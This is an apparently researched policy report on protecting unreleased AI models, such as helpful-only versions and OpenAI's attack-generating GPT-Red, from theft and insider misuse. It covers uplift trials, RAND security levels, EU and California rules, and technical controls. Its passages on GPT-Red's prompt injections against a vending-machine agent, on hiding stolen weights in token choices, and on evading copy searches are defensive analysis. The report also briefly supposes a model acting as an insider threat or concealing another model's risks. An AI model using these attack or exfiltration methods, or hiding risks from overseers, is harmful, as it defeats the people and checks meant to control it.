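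The numbers are too small to support fine distinctions. The people using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those using the newer Opus 4.6, probably more because of who was in each group, or the extra day the Opus 4.5 group had to finish, than because the model got worse. Working as an agent with no biologist involved, the model wrote protocols about as good as those the biologists wrote with its help. If that holds up, an insider would not need to know much biology to get a draft of this quality, but would need to know a good deal to find its errors.

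Later trials are larger in scope but have weaker controls. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by pairing each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using language models and asking each pair to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Most of the participants in Anthropic's human trials of Mythos 5 used a helpful-only version.

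The 72.5 days is an estimate, since no team did the task without the model. When the exercise was repeated in September with Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had the specialists. Both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge, though neither shows that it can do so for a weapon. When five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe, they reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The comparison was clearer in chemistry, where non-experts with the model did significantly better than a group with only the internet.

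The pattern continued in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for a trial with two new scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the second. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but he doubts that this method will detect when a model crosses it.

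None of these trials measures what an insider gains from removing refusals. That would take two groups using the same model, one with safeguards and one without. The Mythos Preview trial compared a helpful-only model with an older model, so the difference between 4.3 and 6.6 mixes the effect of a more capable model with any effect of removing refusals.

Some evidence suggests that a thief or insider would gain less from the absence of refusals than it seems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave some novices language models and others only internet access, with up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards. For questions like those, a helpful-only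 model would save a user little trouble. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which fits the result for Anthropic's agent.

But Zhang's participants were answering computer-based research problems, many of which a legitimate biologist might ask about. Refusals matter more when the request is openly harmful. Anthropic reports that refusals lowered the finished Mythos 5.1's results in weapons-related trials and some automated tests, so it used the helpful-only version there. The gap is clearest in Anthropic's influence-campaign test, where only the helpful-only version of Opus 5 would take part. Anthropic found in September that the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was better at running such a campaign than Opus 5 had been. An insider with access to the helpful-only version therefore gains an ability that grows with each model and that the public product does not offer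 if it refuses reliably.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns written plans, and someone who writes a better protocol may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a randomized trial with novices, notes that studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare and that most had ten or fewer participants or were short.

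### Trained attackers and their attacks

OpenAI published no success rate for the attacker it trained against its Atlas browsing agent, but its *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) gives figures for a later attacker of the same name. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and trained it against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

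OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of a published prompt injection challenge that was not part of its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. By the end of its training, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

A test on a real system is better evidence of what a thief could do. GPT-Red was tested against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It was given a description of the system and practiced on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's actions. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order. Unlike the Atlas attacker, GPT-Red worked from a description and the agent's visible actions. A criminal could plausibly obtain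 or imitate these, so a stolen attacker model could be useful against systems whose internal reasoning the thief cannot read.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. (OpenAI treats attacks planted in web pages or developer tools as a separate category.) The 0.05% is a share of individual attempts, so it isn't comparable to the 84%, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded. A fairer before-and-after comparison uses one family of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. These worked up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 and work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

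A stolen collection of attacks would therefore be useful mainly against older models that customers still use, and perhaps against other companies' models, whose developers have never seen those attacks. OpenAI reports no test of GPT-Red on a competitor's model, so the evidence for the second use comes from human attackers. In one public contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models from several companies, and about 3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so human attacks do transfer between companies, at least in part. An attacker model trained against one company's models might find weaknesses specific to them, or general ones that humans had missed, and nobody has published a measurement that would show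 which.

### The value of each asset

The objection is right that the helpful-only version adds very little for a thief who already has ordinary weights and knows how to train models. But this doesn't justify relaxing protection of either version. If ordinary weights are nearly as dangerous as helpful-only ones, a lab should protect the ordinary weights just as carefully.

An unskilled thief gains more from the helpful-only version, though this advantage may not last. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. If stolen weights spread online, one skilled volunteer could remove the refusals for everyone else. The helpful-only version would matter most if the theft stayed secret and the thief could afford the hardware but had no expert to help.

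The objection does not apply to someone with only inference access, who cannot retrain the model. A helpful-only version would probably help that person little with general biology questions, which public models already answer, and much more with a working exploit or a covert influence campaign. This gain matters most for insider misuse, but the evidence on it is also the thinnest, because the published trials lack the comparison needed to measure it.

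Judging by gpt-oss, a thief who stole a maliciously fine-tuned model would get from its specialist training a modest gain in biology and almost none in hacking. Better data or a stronger model might change that.

Attack-generation models are the hardest of these assets to replace. A thief can cheaply remove a model's refusals, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and against defenders that an outsider would have to build. In a test of ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than an ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had only instructed to attack. Researchers have already published ways to make a helpful-only model, so a thief would gain little from a lab's recipe for one, but a recipe for something like GPT-Red could save a rival or a state a great deal of experimentation.

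## Standards proposed for protecting model weights

RAND matched its five grades of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, with no compliance test, but they have become a common yardstick. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies names RAND's study as guidance that companies can compare their security with, and a 2026 proposal for protecting internal models uses RAND's grades directly.

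### Five levels of protection

A company at any level also needs everything that the lower levels require.

| Level | Should stop most attacks by | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights, an access log, ordinary commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical login keys; a record of sensitive actions that nobody can edit; an outside security test |
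| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central storage sites; interfaces that make copying hard; caps on access; multi-party authorization; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | States, in their standard operations (OC4) | Weights on physically separate machines; egress limits built into the hardware; encryption while the model runs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof devices; armed guards; eight independent layers |

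Each independent layer should hold even if all the others fail, and RAND counts the whole system as having failed if testers break any layer. Higher security levels need more layers because stronger attackers are likely to have several unknown software flaws ready to use.

RAND wrote the levels for five settings, including internal deployment and the research environment, where staff retrain large models. The levels therefore cover a helpful-only snapshot on a research server if its weights are worth securing. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that anyone can download, which makes sense for the released gpt-oss. This leaves open what OpenAI should do with its maliciously fine-tuned version, because the dangerous additions are not public.

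### Insiders and the number of people with access

At SL2, the entire relevant development team can still have access to the weights. RAND warns that this level does not defend against insiders, although they are among the biggest risks a company at SL2 faces.

SL3 introduces caps on how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. Permissions expire unless the company renews them. A lab with a dozen snapshots would do best to apply the caps across the whole company, since separate caps for each snapshot could give hundreds of people access.

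The company also checks every employee's background and, every six months, screens anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It trains staff to report worrying behavior by colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest. The company hires outside testers and gives them employee credentials so they can try what a malicious insider would.

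RAND's experts disagreed about how strictly to cap the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Interfaces that let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights ease this conflict, because fewer people then need direct access.

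None of these caps covers people who only send prompts. That is reasonable for a commercial model, which the public can prompt too, but it leaves a large gap for a helpful-only model. A company could stay within every cap while letting a thousand employees ask the model for anything they liked.

SL3's other rules about prompts fit safety testing badly. The company should monitor for and block questions about dangerous content, and a sufficiently capable model should have no separate interface that bypasses the limits or monitoring. Taken literally, these rules would prevent much of the testing that helpful-only models and reduced-safeguard configurations exist for. RAND was writing about theft and probably did not have such tests in mind. A lab could follow the spirit of the rules by turning off blocking for an approved test while keeping the logs and a human reviewer.

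The limits on outgoing data also protect weights better than they protect text. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need decades to remove a terabyte of weights, but a gigabyte can hold more than a hundred million words, more than enough for a collection of working attacks.

At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a program comparable to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. Changes to the code that controls access are delayed by at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. To guard against pressure from the top, the company vets its investors and tells staff how to contact outsiders such as the FBI if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official. At SL5 nobody, however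 senior, works with the system alone.

### What companies could build soon

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good industry practice applied without gaps. Many organizations already had many of these measures in place in 2024. SL3 takes more work, and part of the burden falls on researchers, because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users full access to the weights.

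SL4 depended on technology that was not ready. The experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a protected part of the chip while a program uses it. In mid-2024, the version for AI chips was too immature for everyday use. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the necessary isolation and that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict security review. It judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years, so RAND advised companies in a hurry to start on the slowest items while finishing the lower levels.

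The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The SL5 Task Force has since taken up the hardest level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes it as about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to have the option of deploying SL5 by roughly 2028. Thiergart, who co-leads it, argues that governments' methods for protecting secrets would not transfer easily to AI companies. Security clearances take too long, and many technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programs would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote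 data center. Companies also lack the time to move their supply chains onshore. Thiergart would prefer to start by making the systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives an attacker another way in.

Thiergart lists as an open problem whether a model at SL5 could keep answering prompts at all. This is a serious obstacle for a commercial product but a smaller one for a model used only for testing. RAND assumed that companies need their models available online, but a helpful-only test model has no customers, so a lab could put it on an isolated network and lose mainly convenience. On that network, an attack-generation model could practice against simulated targets, as GPT-Red did, but could not attack real systems outside. Training such a model in isolation would be harder because training requires more computing power.

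### Protecting the recipes

A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its training methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define a separate scale, insight security levels 1 to 5, matched to the same five grades of attacker. It supplements the weight levels rather than replacing them, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

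The main principle is compartmentalization, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know a whole method and few machines hold it. The divisions become stricter from level 2 upward. Levels 1 and 2 are basic good practice. Level 3 adds formal labels for sensitive data, an insider threat program, separated networks and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably start on levels 1 to 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work by requiring shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without a government's help.

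The framework concerns techniques that improve AI systems in general, but a recipe for an attacker like GPT-Red fits that description well. A lab could divide the recipe by having one team build the defending models and another design the attacker's rewards, so that no single departing employee could easily reproduce all of it. Similar measures would not protect the recipe for a helpful-only model, because researchers have already published it.

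Neither scale covers collections of successful attacks, since they are not weights and most are not training methods. They would get only the general protection that RAND recommends for a company's network and other sensitive files. Compartmentalization has limits here too, because the people who fix a product need to see the attacks that break it.

### What the law and the White House accord require

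RAND's levels are not binding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published in July 2025, is also voluntary to sign, but it gives companies a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

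Each signer sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security should stop. The goal must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which comes close to SL3. It has to include states only if the company expects them to attack. The Code also lists measures, but a signer may replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

Several of the measures specifically protect unreleased weights. The company keeps a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it does not manage. The registry would help the company find snapshots left on a server and forgotten. At least every six months, the company rechecks which people and software have access. It also limits how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that lack special protection. RAND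 gives three numbers for this limit, but the Code gives none.

To protect against insiders, the Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. Under this wording, someone who can only prompt a helpful-only model would not need a check. The Code also calls for training in recognizing insider threats and periodic tests of staff integrity.

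*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company prevents insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The law sets no minimum level of security. A company may withhold details from the published version to protect its cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

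Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them, although a state official could notice if a company left out its helpful-only models.

The law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Other kinds of incident are reportable, but the law would probably not require a company to report the theft of a helpful-only model if there was no known harm. Most insider misuse would also fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires that the model act without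 meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover an attack in which an employee personally directed an attack-generation model against a victim.

The newest set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. The "morally binding" label means that signers face no legal penalty, though federal legislation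 may follow.

The accord was given deadlines in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the president's AI task force met the signers, and that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for internal controls and board reviews will follow in January. The minimum standards for controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they need are agreed.

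### Models that never leave the company

Of these rules, Europe's Code most clearly covers versions of a model that a company never releases. Its security duties last until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so they should cover helpful-only versions and old snapshots. Before selling a model, the company must give the EU's AI Office a report describing the versions it uses and those it sells, and how their safeguards differ. An attack-generation model that never goes on sale would not trigger a report of its own.

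The Code's testing rules also mention helpful-only models by name. Companies must give their evaluation teams suitable access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and must give outside evaluators adequate access too. This makes the tests more informative, but it also lets more people use the most permissive models. To address this, the Code calls for "appropriate security measures" but does not specify them.

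A model is exempt from the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The Code will therefore stop requiring protection for older helpful-only models as downloadable models improve. That does little harm if the downloadable model is better at everything. The exemption is harder to apply to a model specialized for generating attacks, which might be worse than a downloadable model at most tasks but much better at writing prompt injections.

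SB 53 covers most derivatives because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning. A helpful-only version of a model above that threshold is therefore covered, but an attack-generation model trained from a much smaller one might not be. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk to include risk from storing a model, so a company can't ignore a model merely because nobody is using it. But lending a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a lab can give a helpful-only version to outside testers without publishing the transparency report that a new release requires.

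Whether the White House accord covers helpful-only models will probably depend on the January standards. The term "frontier models" could easily include their helpful-only versions, but a narrow definition based on products would exclude them. An auditor who examines only released models would miss most versions without safeguards.

### Protection graded by capability

Most of these texts tie the strength of protection to a model's capabilities. The Code lets companies phase in security as capabilities rise, but requires the Security Goal to reflect at least their models' current and expected capabilities. SB 53 requires companies to describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the protections they apply based on their assessments. RAND lets companies consider "other safety concerns" when choosing a security level, but has no separate level for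 models without refusals.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached "Critical" capability, its highest category, or is expected to reach it soon, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The policy is unusual in covering internal models at all. But a helpful-only version could be more dangerous than the public product without being Critical, and a company may never test a small derivative that it uses only for research.

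Grading models by capability makes sense when the danger is theft by a skilled group, because the ordinary and helpful-only versions of a model are worth nearly the same to such thieves. It works badly for inference access because it gives both versions the same grade, even though the lack of refusals matters much more there.

### The proposal for differential security

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", in which a company would identify the internal models that pose more risk than its leading public model and give them stronger protection by default. The minimum would be security able to stop an OC4 attacker (roughly SL4). Companies would commit to this jointly by updating their published safety policies.

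The first step is an inventory of all internally deployed models. It would include helpful-only models, maliciously fine-tuned models, model organisms and permissive models for specialists, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. It would also include infrastructure models, which companies build for internal work such as helping with AI research or monitoring other models. These may be dangerous even with all their refusals intact, because they can have access to the systems that train and run the company's other models.

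An automated process would then triage every model on the list to decide which ones need full testing. It would assess each model's risk based on its abilities, its access to internal systems, what an attacker could do with a stolen copy, and how it differs from the model it came from, including any safeguards the company has removed. Two versions with identical test scores could therefore get different protection, which would not happen on a scale based on capability alone. Companies might use AI for the triage, but they would then need to guard against one model concealing another's risks.

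Only some internal models would move to the higher standard, and companies could build SL4 in stages. They would work out which improvements are possible now, set dates for them and report on progress. The proposal also asks companies to survey their staff about how stricter security would affect their work, on the view that an architecture nobody wants to work in will not last. Starting with a limited set of models would let a company test the measures before extending them to everything.

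The plan's main weakness is that a state can steal a less protected copy of the model. If a lab kept its helpful-only version at SL4 and the ordinary weights of the same model at SL3, an OC4 attacker would take the ordinary weights and remove the refusals. The extra protection is worth most when the internal model has no public counterpart, as with a stronger model the lab has not yet released or an attack-generation model like GPT-Red. For a helpful-only version of a current product, the lab would have to protect both copies at the higher level, losing much of the savings the differential approach was meant to provide.

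The extra protection could still reduce misuse by insiders if it restricted prompting as well as copying, but the proposal is vague about whether it would. Its minimum list of threats covers a stolen model, a model compromised by an attacker, and a model that itself acts as an insider threat. It has no separate entry for an employee who misuses a helpful-only model through access the company granted. A lab that adopted the list would need to add that case and a cap on how many people can prompt the model. RAND's levels also lack such a cap.

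## How the technical and personnel controls work

Suppose a lab needs a helpful-only version of its newest model for a six-week biology test. The version starts as one snapshot on a training cluster, and no copy should remain after the test. Until then, the lab has to let a few people use the model while preventing them, and anyone who breaks into their accounts, from stealing it or using it for anything else.

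### From the first snapshot to an approved test

A lab can protect only the copies it knows about, so its training system should automatically add each model snapshot to an inventory when saving it. A useful entry lists the owner, the parent model, the safeguards the team removed, the test that justifies the model, the location of each copy and the deletion date. The parent matters because its ordinary weights would be nearly as useful to a skilled thief, so a lab that tightens security around one version needs to find the other.

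Researchers also copy models without recording it. RAND recommends either blocking unapproved copies or searching the network for them regularly. A search program can compute each file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with the hashes in the inventory. Compressing a file changes its hash, so a deliberate thief can evade this search, and it mostly catches careless colleagues. The lab can also set its servers to refuse any model missing from the inventory. This keeps a forgotten snapshot from being used again but doesn't stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere.

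Next, the lab encrypts the snapshot and keeps it in as few places as possible, though in May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, so the lab has to guard the key as well. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper. RAND therefore recommends that companies hold keys in a dedicated management system that never stores them in readable form. At higher security levels, it also recommends that the machines holding weights or keys do nothing else, since a flaw in an unrelated program could expose them.

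Multi-party authorization is most useful when the system releases the key. A tester asks for the model and names the project, and a second person, preferably from another team, checks the request against the test plan. The key system releases the key only if it has both approvals, and only to one particular machine. RAND, which applies the two-person rule to changes in sensitive code, warns that the rule is worthless if people can get around it, for example through a "force" option or by opening the files directly. The rule also weakens when approvers get so many requests that they stop reading them. Someone who can edit the list of approvers can approve anything, so changes to that list also need two people.

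Each approval should cover one project and then expire. In the biology test, the testers' access would end automatically after six weeks, so a criminal who found one of their passwords a year later couldn't use it to reach the model. An expiry date doesn't prevent misuse during the six weeks, however, and it offers little protection if managers renew access with one click.

Allowlisting restricts a computer to programs on an approved list. An intruder who reaches the server can't start an unapproved tool that compresses the weights and sends them out. RAND also suggests keeping a read-only master copy of all the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the running software with it to detect tampering and honest mistakes.

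Researchers' ordinary tools are hard to secure because they can do almost anything. A machine that is allowed to run Python code will run any Python code. One of RAND's solutions is to give researchers a few narrow functions instead. To retrain a model, for example, a researcher could send in data, receive the output of the model's last layer and send back corrections, without reading the weights. Even a narrow function can leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight by its position, a short program could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. The security team therefore has to consider how much a function would reveal over a billion calls.

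RAND suggests an isolated network for work that needs more freedom than that. Researchers can run any code on a computer that has no outside connection and no working USB ports, in a room where storage devices are not allowed. This costs more and is harder to scale up. The lab can test the isolation by planting a program inside the network that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an internet address. Any message that reaches the address shows that the isolation has failed.

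### Egress limits and small files

Test results have to leave the protected network, and an egress limit caps how fast any data can leave. For illustration, at 10 megabits per second, 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 18.5 days to transfer, while a 2-gigabyte file would take about 27 minutes.

RAND suggests a far tighter limit for labs defending against state attackers. The total data leaving the protected area in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits a second.

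| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At about 25 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| The same weights, stored at a quarter of the precision | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| An add-on file | 2 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 7 days |
| A collection of attacks | 100 megabytes | 80 seconds | 9 hours |
| One exploit | 10 kilobytes | Less than a hundredth of a second | 3 seconds |

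The top row overstates how long a theft would take, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits, and many large models consist of specialized parts, some of which might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full weights. At 10 megabits a second, stealing it would take less than two days instead of 18.5. The limit also has to cover all connections together, since ten accounts at 10 megabits a second each could move the full weights just as quickly. RAND would enforce the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more, because an intruder who controls a server can change its software settings.

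The add-on file in the table is a common product of fine-tuning. Developers can leave a model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers that the computer loads alongside them. If those numbers were trained to stop the model from refusing, the ordinary model plus this file is a helpful-only model. Someone who already has the ordinary weights, or can load files into a system that runs them, needs only the file. Because the file is small, a limit that makes stealing the weights take weeks would barely delay stealing the file.

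The lab should therefore give the add-on file its own inventory entry, encryption key and approvals, and store it separately from the weights it works with. The lab's servers should also refuse to load any add-on that the lab hasn't digitally signed. This protection helps most against people who couldn't make such a file themselves. The file is useless without the model it was trained on.

Limits on transfer speed do almost nothing to protect the smallest items, so someone has to check what is leaving. In a biology test, the only thing that needs to leave may be a table of scores. The lab can block every other kind of file and have a second person read the table before it leaves.

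### Deletion

When the test ends, the lab has to delete the snapshot, any add-on files, the backups and the temporary copies that servers make to load the model faster. Finding and overwriting terabytes on many machines is slow and easy to get wrong. If the lab has kept every copy encrypted, it can instead destroy the key, which makes them all unreadable at once.

Deleting a model by destroying its encryption key works only if nobody has a copy of the key. For its highest security level, RAND describes a policy under which no one can recover a lost key by any means. Most companies would find that alarming for data they need, but it makes the deletion of an unwanted model credible. Destroying the key does not affect copies that someone decrypted earlier, which is one reason to keep the model's inventory entry, with its list of locations and users, after the model is deleted.

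A lab can also replace a deleted helpful-only model by making another from the ordinary weights. The replacement may behave slightly differently, which is inconvenient if the lab uses one helpful-only model as an auditor and wants comparable results over several years.

### Protection while the model runs

Disk encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the chips must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. In an ordinary data center, anyone who controls the server's operating system can then read the weights from memory, as can someone with physical access and the right equipment.

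Confidential computing closes most of this gap with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip creates the sealed area and loads the software that will run the model. It then produces a signed record of exactly what it loaded, in a step called attestation. The lab's key system checks the record and releases the key only if the software is the approved version. From then on, the weights are readable only inside the sealed area, and the hardware encrypts them when they travel between the processor and the AI chips. RAND adds the condition that the software inside must be fixed in advance, audited and unable to output anything except the model's answers, because otherwise it could leak the weights.

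According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the hardware design protects against an administrator who reads a machine's memory and an attacker who takes unencrypted weights from a disk. It does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, against that program writing prompts and answers to a log, or against a compromised administrator of the key-release system. Labs have to worry about that kind of insider, so they still need the two-person rule for releasing keys.

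NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed one called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a small device between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic, which can reveal the secret keys the hardware uses to sign its attestation records. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass for a sealed one and run AI workloads on NVIDIA chips without the protection. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so guards and locked rooms remain part of the defense, and a lab that rents machines in someone else's data center depends on that company's guards.

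Speed used to be the main objection to confidential computing, and the measurements vary a good deal:

- Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that NVIDIA's H100 chips handled 4 to 8% less work, with smaller losses on larger jobs.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) puts the loss at 11.5 to 20.2% when many users send requests at once.
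- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 1 to 3% on newer chips with carefully configured software, and 30 to 40% with some standard setups.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the difference to the instructions that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Encrypting these instructions adds at least 12 millionths of a second to each one, and a model may need more than a hundred of them for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of the delay. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure. They measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

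A helpful-only model that serves a dozen testers could lose 20% of its speed with little inconvenience to them. Lost speed matters more during training, if a lab wants to protect an attack-generation model from the start. Asad and Grunseid found a slowdown of 10 to 13% with eight chips, but a large training run uses thousands. The sealed area also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

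### Purpose-built hardware for weights

The sealed area still depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design called a secure weight module. It borrows from hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that protect the internet's most important encryption keys. Those boxes use a key on request without ever revealing it, and a secure weight module would likewise run a whole model without revealing its weights. The design ranked eighth in importance among the field's priorities, and confidential computing ranked fourth, in a ranking that more than 20 experts helped produce.

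The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. The lab would write the weights once into a separate part of the memory, and fixed circuits would let the module compute with them but never output them. A second circuit would check that the chip performs only permitted operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

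Nobody has built a secure weight module. Gekker and colleagues think a finished one is probably several years from production, and they cite leading firms' estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. The module would need something close to a full AI processor, whereas a hardware security module holds a fairly simple chip. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. Some of them work for security companies that could profit from their recommendations.

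A finished helpful-only model would suit such a device well, because testers only need to send prompts and read answers. Researchers who want to retrain the model or study its inner workings would need another arrangement, and probably another copy. Even if the device worked perfectly, the model would still answer an employee's dangerous questions, because, as RAND points out, such a device does not protect against people who abuse their legitimate access.

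### Checking answers for hidden data

However well a lab guards the weights, the model's answers have to leave the server, and an intruder who controls the server can hide data in them. A model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. The intruder can use a code to make that choice instead. Where two tokens fit equally well, one might stand for 0 and the other for 1. The text reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a user collects the bits.

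Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. The model's "random" choice of each token follows from a starting number called a seed. If the lab records the seed with each prompt and answer, a separate trusted computer can repeat the calculation for a random sample of answers and see which tokens an uncompromised server would have chosen. This takes less computing than writing the answers did, because the computer can check all the tokens in an answer in one pass.

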